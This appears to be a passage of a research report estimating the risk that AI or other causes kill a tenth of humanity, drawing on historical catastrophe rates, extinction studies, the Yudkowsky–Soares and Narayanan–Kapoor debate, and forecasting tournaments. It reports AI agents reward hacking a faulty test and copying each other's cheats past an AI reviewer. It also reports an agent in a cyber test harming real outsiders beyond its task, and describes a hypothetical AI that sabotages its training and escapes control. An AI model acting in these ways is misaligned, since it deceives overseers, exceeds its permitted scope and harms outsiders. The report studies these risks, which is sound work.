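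Copies can also fail together because one influences the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, about four-fifths of them running the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to try to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, but it cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

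In some experiments the agents worked in teams and could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. The results for gpt-5.6-luna, which come from several experiments, show how much an agent's surroundings mattered:

| Agent's situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team file with only honest work | 4% |
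| Team file with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Team file with a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour had cheated | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour had cheated | 44% |

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In the first round of one team experiment, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

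A developer who tested only single agents could have concluded that this model rarely cheated, although it nearly always did after seeing an accepted cheat. The AI reviewer, another copy of gpt-5.6-luna, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but many agents who saw the rejected code still copied the idea. The agents who copied cheats may have treated acceptance as permission, or learned a method that worked.

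The cheating also had clear limits. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. This effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

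Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the team file did not label the cheat as accepted, and 82% cheated if it did. In another experiment, with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports an experiment with a milder result. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 unproved mathematical statements to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Only 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Vaid notes that the agents that reported it had no way to stop it.

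Copying a cheat on a programming problem is very different from helping to kill people, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results are better evidence about how failures spread than about how harmful they would be. They show that copies of a model can misbehave together without secretly agreeing to, and that using several different models could limit the damage. But another team found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so no developer's models are reliably immune.

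### How people drove other species extinct

Humans have already been a new and unusually capable threat to other species, so some researchers use extinctions to think about AI. More formally, *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

According to Steinhardt, the fossil record suggests that an average species has about a one in a million chance of dying out in any given year. At that rate, about 4% of mammal species should have disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Around 34% did, including nearly all the largest ones. Koch and Barnosky concluded in a review that people were the main cause in many places and that a changing climate made the losses worse. Africa lost the fewest, probably because its animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors.

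The hunters could wipe out a species without meaning to if they killed animals slightly faster than the animals could breed and had enough other food to keep going when the species became rare. A population of 100,000 animals that shrinks by 0.3% a year falls to a single animal in less than 4,000 years. In a 25-year human generation it shrinks by only about 7%, which hunters might not notice.

Habitat loss is usually the greatest danger to other species today. Using a study by Hoffmann and colleagues, Steinhardt counted about 360 species endangered by habitat loss, 250 by invasive species and disease, 130 by hunting and fishing, and 40 by climate change, pollution and natural disasters. A farmer who clears a forest for the land may never think about the birds. Similarly, an AI system might harm people by using land, energy or materials they need, without aiming to kill them.

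### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People have more control over AI systems than animals had over the hunters who wiped them out, because people build the systems, can test and change them, and can usually turn them off. People can also recognise a danger they have never met before and organise against it, whereas an island bird has to evolve a fear of rats. Barak thinks the gradual release of AI models has helped people understand the risks. If so, people may be more like Africa's mammals, which had time to adapt to hunters, though people have much less time.

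Humans are also much harder to wipe out than most large mammals. There are over 8 billion of them, they live in almost every climate, and they can eat many kinds of food. AI currently depends on people, while human hunters could live without any particular species of large animal.

Humans drove many species extinct, but this evidence is closer to a single case than to hundreds because it involves only one unusually intelligent species. Steinhardt looked for evidence on whether more intelligent species tend to drive less intelligent ones extinct. The closest study he found was instead about mammals' own risk of extinction, and concluded that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out.

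Extinction rates also can't show how often a tenth of a population dies within five years, because a species can lose a tenth of its members in one bad winter and recover without leaving any trace in the fossil record. The comparison is most useful as a reminder that a capable group can do enormous harm without intending it.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied whether AI could kill every human being, but not whether an AI system would want to. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive threat of extinction. Vermeer describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

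Vermeer and his colleagues examined whether nuclear war, disease or geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could cause human extinction. They concluded that a nuclear war would be a terrible disaster but would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system could launch every warhead in the world. They found engineered disease a plausible route to extinction, although isolated communities would be very hard to reach. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team also concluded that ordinary climate change would not make people extinct, but that a huge, deliberate effort to heat the planet could.

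All these routes would be immensely difficult, according to Vermeer, and none could lead to extinction by accident. An AI system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do the harm
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on after human society had collapsed

Vermeer accepts that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better monitoring for epidemics and more research on AI safety.

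### Losing control before anyone dies

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on such dangers, replied that the study addressed the wrong question. It argued that an AI system trying to gain power would not have to kill everyone first. It gave the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. Once in control, an AI system would have as much time as it needed to do anything else, including causing extinction. The Observatory also objected that a system more intelligent than people might use methods that the study's three researchers had not thought of.

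Taking control would require much less than causing extinction, so this is a serious gap in RAND's study. But the Dutch example is weaker than it seems, because the Netherlands was already losing to a large invading army, its government continued the war from London, and the occupiers depended on Dutch farmers, workers and officials. The example shows that a small number of deaths can lead people to give up control, but not how an AI system would get the forces needed to make them surrender.

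The claim that an advanced system might use unknown methods is hard to test. It is a reason not to treat RAND's list as complete, but it is not evidence of how likely an unknown method is to work. The Observatory acknowledges that these arguments are speculative.

Most of the obstacles to human extinction that RAND found would not apply to the death of a tenth of humanity. Nobody would have to reach isolated communities or kill the last survivors. An AI system could cause that many deaths without outlasting human society or having the goal of killing anyone. A mistaken warning that led a president to start a nuclear war could be enough. Xia and colleagues estimate that famine after a nuclear war could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, which is compatible with RAND's conclusion that such a war would leave survivors.

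### Superintelligence or normal technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a sufficiently intelligent AI system built with anything like present methods would probably end humanity. In the book's main scenario, as Barak summarises it, a system called Sable develops a desire to escape. It interferes with its own training, gets out of its developers' control and gains resources by making people depend on it. It then pursues its goals and, as a side effect, makes Earth uninhabitable for humans.

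Sable would have most of the new properties at once. It would adapt to what people do, wouldn't weaken as they die, and eventually wouldn't need them. The scenario therefore requires Sable to gain a long series of abilities, and people to fail to stop it before it has them all. Yudkowsky and Soares think people may get no useful warning, because a system could behave well until it was strong enough to win.

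The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take almost the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Adoption is even slower in areas where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give a system great power before it had proved reliable in less important work. They favour ordinary protections such as audits, limits on access and backup systems.

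The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI system has to be given power or could take it. If people have to hand it over, slow adoption is a strong protection and there will be many chances to learn from smaller failures, but slow adoption would help much less against a system that could take power by deceiving people and breaking into computers. They also disagree about whether a long record of reliability is a reason to trust a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is, while Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a dangerous system to have the same record.

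Neither side's case depends only on how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept very rapid progress in the laboratory and still expect hospitals and power companies to adopt AI slowly. But rapid progress leaves less time to test each system, and Barak notes that nearly a billion people already use ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, however, is mostly about giving AI control of things like power stations, which is very different from asking a chatbot for advice.

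### Barak's five kinds of bad outcome

Barak considers Sable less realistic than a gradual path in which each AI system helps build a more capable and less trustworthy successor. He divides the ways AI could turn out very badly into five overlapping kinds. He does not estimate death tolls, so the last column uses this report's threshold of a tenth of humanity.

| Kind of outcome | What happens | Could a tenth of humanity die? |
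|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | People use AI for an attack, such as a cyberattack or a biological one | Only if the harm became worldwide |
| Misalignment and loss of control | AI systems harm people or take power from them | Possibly, though losing control need not kill anyone |
| Concentration of power | A few people take control of a democracy, or own nearly everything | Not from this alone |
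| Shift towards authoritarian countries | AI lets them dominate democracies | Not from this alone, but the rivalry could lead to war |
| "Hot mess" | Many smaller problems make one another worse | Yes, if they ended in a major war or famine |

If AI turns out badly, Barak's best guess is a "hot mess". In his example, people blame AI for job losses, terrorists use it in an attack, and a frightened government restricts the best models to official use. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to attack. He compares this to the First World War, which grew into a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended.

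A "hot mess" is also the outcome with the most precedent, since most of the deadliest events in history had several causes. None of its steps requires an AI system with unprecedented abilities, so it is easier to believe than Sable. But a story with many steps is still unlikely to happen exactly as told.

Barak warns that protecting against one bad outcome can make another more likely. Restricting the best models makes misuse harder but gives more power to the few people who have access. Similarly, if many organisations use different models, one fault is less likely to affect them all, but there are more models to steal or misuse.

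He is fairly optimistic about misalignment because he thinks present systems show only "bounded misalignment". A model may misunderstand a task, or break a rule to finish it, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing something unrelated. If that is right, developers can use one copy of a model to monitor another, because the copies share no secret goal. In Vaid's experiments the reviewer caught nearly all the cheats, which fits this view. But other agents still copied what the reviewer had rejected, so monitoring alone did not prevent the harm.

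AI systems that help train their successors could make small flaws matter more. Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink from one system to the next, because it is unlikely to stay exactly constant. After 20 generations, it would be almost seven times as large if it grew by 10% each time, but only about an eighth of its original size if it shrank by 10% each time. He believes that developers can make it shrink with enough effort and money, but accepts that nobody has shown this yet.

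### How dangerous present systems are

During tests, AI agents have already taken harmful actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

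The model was still trying to complete the task, which fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment. But the incident shows that bounded misalignment can affect outsiders, and that testers can misjudge what a system can affect. It is not evidence that the model had a goal of killing anyone or could have caused a catastrophe.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had found. It also acknowledged that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, might recognise tests more often, or might change suddenly as they became larger.

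METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it was not a separate investigation of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

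METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Part of Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that its models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. If the same happens with the ability to act in secret, evaluators may find it hard to tell when this part of the argument no longer holds.

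## Whether historical rates say anything about AI

Many good forecasters start from a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened before. The events they choose to count are called the reference class. No AI system has killed a large share of humanity, so a base rate for AI has to come from other events, such as plagues, wars and famines. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt uses this approach in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*.

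### How Steinhardt reached 5%

Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He left out genocides because many happened during wars already on the list. He divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began and kept every event that killed at least 0.1%. This gave him 85 events, including 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics. He counted the Taiping war twice, as a war and as a famine.

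A stricter filter kept only events that lasted less than ten years and killed at least 1% of humanity. Seventeen passed: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of them happened after 1500, or about two a century.

To get from 1% to a tenth, he looked at how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Among events that killed at least 1%, the frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of humanity killed. An event ten times as deadly was therefore about a tenth as common:

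**chance per year of losing at least a share *r* ≈ 0.0002 ÷ *r***

**for a tenth: 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year**

**over 25 years: 1 − (1 − 0.002)^25 ≈ 5%**

### What the 5% depends on

The 5% is an extrapolation, because no event since 1500 is known to have killed a tenth of humanity in under ten years. At Steinhardt's rate of 0.2% a year, we would expect about one such event in that time, and the chance of seeing none is around 35%. The record is therefore compatible with his rate, but also with a much lower one.

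The 1/*r* pattern fails for smaller events. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counted only 0.08 a year. He suggests that historians may have missed some, or that the true curve has a different shape. If the frequency of large events fell as 1/*r*² instead, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity would be 0.02% a year, or 0.5% over 25 years.

Eleven is also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If chance alone caused the variation, the true rate could easily be half as high or nearly twice as high, which would put the 25-year figure between 3% and 9%.

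The disputed death tolls affect which events count. On the lowest estimates, the 1918 influenza and China's Great Leap famine each killed less than 1% of humanity, but removing both from the eleven events would lower the rate by less than a fifth. The Black Death's toll matters much more if we directly count the events that killed more than a tenth of humanity. There has been one such event in the 680 years since the Black Death began, or 0.15% a year, if it killed that many people, and none if it fell just short.

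Statisticians have formulas for estimating the chance of events that have never happened. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses one that puts the yearly chance at 1/(3*n*) after *n* years without an event. For the 526 years since 1500, that gives 0.06% a year, or 1.6% over 25 years.

### Extreme epidemics

Other researchers have fitted curves to deaths from a single cause. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with usable death tolls. It measures an epidemic's intensity as the share of humanity it killed per year. The 1918 influenza was the most intense, at 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

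Above a certain intensity, more intense epidemics were only slightly rarer. The chance of exceeding a given intensity was inversely proportional to that intensity raised to the power 0.71, so a threshold ten times as high was exceeded about a fifth as often. Randomly changing every death toll by up to 50% made little difference to the curve.

The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. Around 1918, an epidemic as intense as that year's influenza could be expected about once every 91 years. At the rate of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019, one could be expected every 400 years or so. Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would shorten the average interval to 127 years.

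An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would need an intensity of 20 deaths per thousand people per year if it lasted five years, or 100 if it lasted one. Extending the curve that far gives one such epidemic every 1,000 to 3,000 years at the recent rate of outbreaks. But no epidemic in the data was that intense, so this estimate assumes that the pattern continues. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now come at least once in 12,000 years.

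The curve excludes epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, and all epidemics after 1945. It may therefore overstate the danger from diseases that modern medicine can treat, and it contains no information about engineered ones.

### Extreme wars

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled the death tolls to the world's population in 2015, so a war that killed 1% of humanity in the year 800 counts the same as one that killed 1% in 1940.

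The largest wars were so much larger than the rest that the fitted curve had an infinite average, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data to remove the upper limit, fitted the curve, and converted the results back. Among conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths, the average was 17.7 million in the data, but the curve implied an average of 36.9 million. The historical average is too low because the worst possible wars are so rare that the record probably doesn't include them.

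Unreliable death tolls hardly changed the shape of the curve. The team randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, repeated this 100,000 times, and found that the fitted average was still infinite in more than 99% of cases. This supports the shape, but random removal would not correct an error that skewed the death tolls of most ancient wars in the same direction.

Conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 50 million people today came about 104 years apart on average. Extrapolating to conflicts that kill a tenth of humanity gives roughly one every 560 years. But many of the recorded conflicts lasted for decades. China's Three Kingdoms period, the deadliest by share of humanity, killed 19% over almost a century, according to the data.

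| Basis | Chance per year of losing a tenth | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's eleven events, falling as 1/*r* | 0.2% | 5% |
| The same events, falling as 1/*r*² | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| No such event since 1500, Baum's formula | 0.06% | 1.6% |
| Epidemics only, Marani and colleagues' curve extended | 0.03–0.1% | 0.8–2.5% |
| Wars of any length, Cirillo and Taleb's curve extended | 0.2% | 4% |

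Every row after the first is a rough calculation from the published figures. The estimates differ by a factor of ten. None makes such an event likely within 25 years, but even the lowest is too high to ignore.

### Whether the rate has changed

A base rate is useful only if the future resembles the period it came from. Steinhardt found no clear trend in catastrophes between 1500 and 1900, but markedly fewer since the 1950s. His wider list has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second half. He thinks better food production and storage may have reduced famines permanently, but that the decline in wars probably depended on American power and may not last.

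Cirillo and Taleb do not think the calm proves anything about war. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths, without scaling for population, came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously, so sixty or seventy years without one is unremarkable. Cirillo, in *Forecasting* (2020), writes that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". But such long, irregular gaps also make a real decline hard to detect, and Cirillo and Taleb accept that their data cannot show whether war has declined.

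Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how often catastrophes happen, because their frequency could depend on economic growth. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before. If catastrophes kept pace with growth, they should be far more common now, but he sees no sign of that.

### From the base rate to AI

Steinhardt then uses his comparison of AI with microbes and organised groups to argue that AI will raise the rate. The argument has four steps:

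1. The events that killed the largest shares of humanity came mainly from large natural events, organisms that copy themselves, and coordinated groups of people.
2. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt to new data and learn to coordinate.
3. A technology with those properties is more likely than most to cause a catastrophe.
4. AI will therefore raise the rate of catastrophes.

He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years, which would more than triple the yearly rate. Only the 5% comes from the count of past events. The 10 points are his own judgement, and someone could accept all four steps and still add only one point.

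#### Whether survivors see a fair sample

Historians can study only the disasters that humanity survived, so the list in the first step might omit the worst causes, and the true rate might be higher than it looks.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much this matters. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

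**e^(−μt)**

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so the risk was almost certainly lower.

The team then corrected for the fact that only a species that survives long enough to develop science can make this calculation. In their simplest model, the correction changed the limit by less than a factor of two. If extinction were common, most of the few species that developed science would have done so quickly, so humanity's long history is evidence against a high extinction rate. The correction could be large only if science always took nearly 200,000 years to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

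Survivor bias is an even smaller problem for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, since nine-tenths remain to record it. A more serious problem is that people's circumstances have changed. Baum argues that our ancestors' survival is weak evidence about a civilisation that depends on global trade and electricity, even for old hazards such as volcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limit does not cover dangers our ancestors never faced.

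A short record says little about the risk from AI, because the estimate depends on when we start counting. Baum's formula gives a risk of 8% a year if we count the four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but 0.5% a year if we count from 1956, when researchers founded the field.

#### Whether AI copies and coordinates in the relevant way

A virus needs only a host to multiply, but a large AI model needs expensive chips that people own and can switch off. Most models also don't permanently learn from what they encounter after training. Steinhardt suggests that AI could coordinate better than people because humans evolved to work in groups of about 150, but armies and governments already organise millions.

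These are good reasons to expect AI to spread less freely than a microbe. They are weaker once suitable chips are running in data centres around the world, because a new copy then needs no new hardware. Agents can also adapt without retraining, as they did when cheating spread in Vaid's experiments, though organising a war would be far harder.

#### What the record of earlier technologies shows

The main objection to the third step is that no earlier technology has directly caused a catastrophe of this size. Steinhardt accepts that this should lower anyone's estimate for AI, but replies that almost none of those technologies could copy themselves, adapt and coordinate.

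The reply is only partly convincing, because he chose those properties by looking at disasters. Most microbes harm nobody, and most organised groups never start a war. To learn how dangerous copying and coordination are, we would also have to count the harmless cases, and there are far too many to list. But a lack of past disasters can also make something look safer than it is. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 without killing a tenth of humanity, yet few people would conclude that they cannot.

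AI could also prevent some catastrophes. Steinhardt mentions that it could help with famine and climate change, and could reduce political unrest if it makes people richer. He still expects the overall effect to be harmful, but the historical record cannot show how much harm AI will cause or prevent.

### What forecasters have predicted

Forecasters can combine base rates with other evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

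Steinhardt's historical rate implies about a 14% chance by 2100, which lies between the two forecasts. The superforecasters therefore expected the rest of the century to be safer than the past five centuries, even with AI.

The groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar and the institute report that the median AI expert put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. They put the risk of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI.

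*By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers a fall of that size within any five-year period. Births offset some deaths, so this is usually a stricter test than the death of a tenth of humanity. Yet in August 2025 the combined forecast was 35%, higher than that of either group in the tournament. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and forecasters have little to gain from being right about 2100.

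The newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Date | Forecasters | Event by 2100 | Median forecast |
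|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Experts | A tenth die, any cause | 20% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | A tenth die, any cause | 9% |
| 2022 | AI experts | A tenth die because of AI | 12% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | A tenth die because of AI | 2.13% |
| August 2025 | 398 Metaculus users | Population falls by a tenth, any cause | 35% (combined forecast) |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts, slow progress | A tenth die because of AI | 2% |
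| May–June 2026 | AI experts, rapid progress | A tenth die because of AI | 10% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts, rapid progress | A tenth die, any cause | 15% |

Even with rapid progress, the experts' total of 15% is close to what Steinhardt's historical rate implies. But the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI, so these experts seem to think the older causes have become much less dangerous. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

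The speed of AI progress matters even more in the near term. The experts' median estimate of the risk from AI by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage.

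Forecasts for smaller disasters vary just as much. In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various causes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten. For natural pandemics, they could start from four qualifying pandemics in a century, which implies about 34% per decade, and they settled on 22%. They had no such record for AI, and individual answers ran from 1% to 40%, with a combined estimate of 10%. One forecaster assumed a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and 20% if it didn't:

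**0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%**

Every number in that sum is a personal judgement, so the arithmetic makes the forecaster's reasoning clear without making the answer more reliable.

### Why the groups did not converge

The tournament paid people for persuasive arguments, yet few changed their minds. Some participants later blamed the format, which required them to debate dozens of questions in written comments. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

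The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten adds that when probabilities are very low, forecasters gain little by working out whether the right answer is 0.4% or 3%.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. It asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

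After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute found moderate evidence that neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explained the remaining disagreement. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

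Predictions about the next few years explained little of the gap. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

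Much of the disagreement was about which reference class to use. The sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly and in which nothing has ever wiped out humanity, while the concerned group started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps. Anyone who expects a break with the past has to rely on such arguments, so the sceptics' distrust of them and their choice of reference class reinforce each other. More facts about past plagues and wars would not show which comparison is right.

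### How the short-run predictions turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%.

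Across all the settled questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and both had been too optimistic about green technology. The typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so the results so far give little reason to trust either side's figures for 2100. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which suggests that their risk estimates were too low, but correcting that mistake might not bring them into line with the experts. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar and the institute asked superforecasters to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human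 labour throughout the economy. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still half of what the experts had estimated without the assumption.
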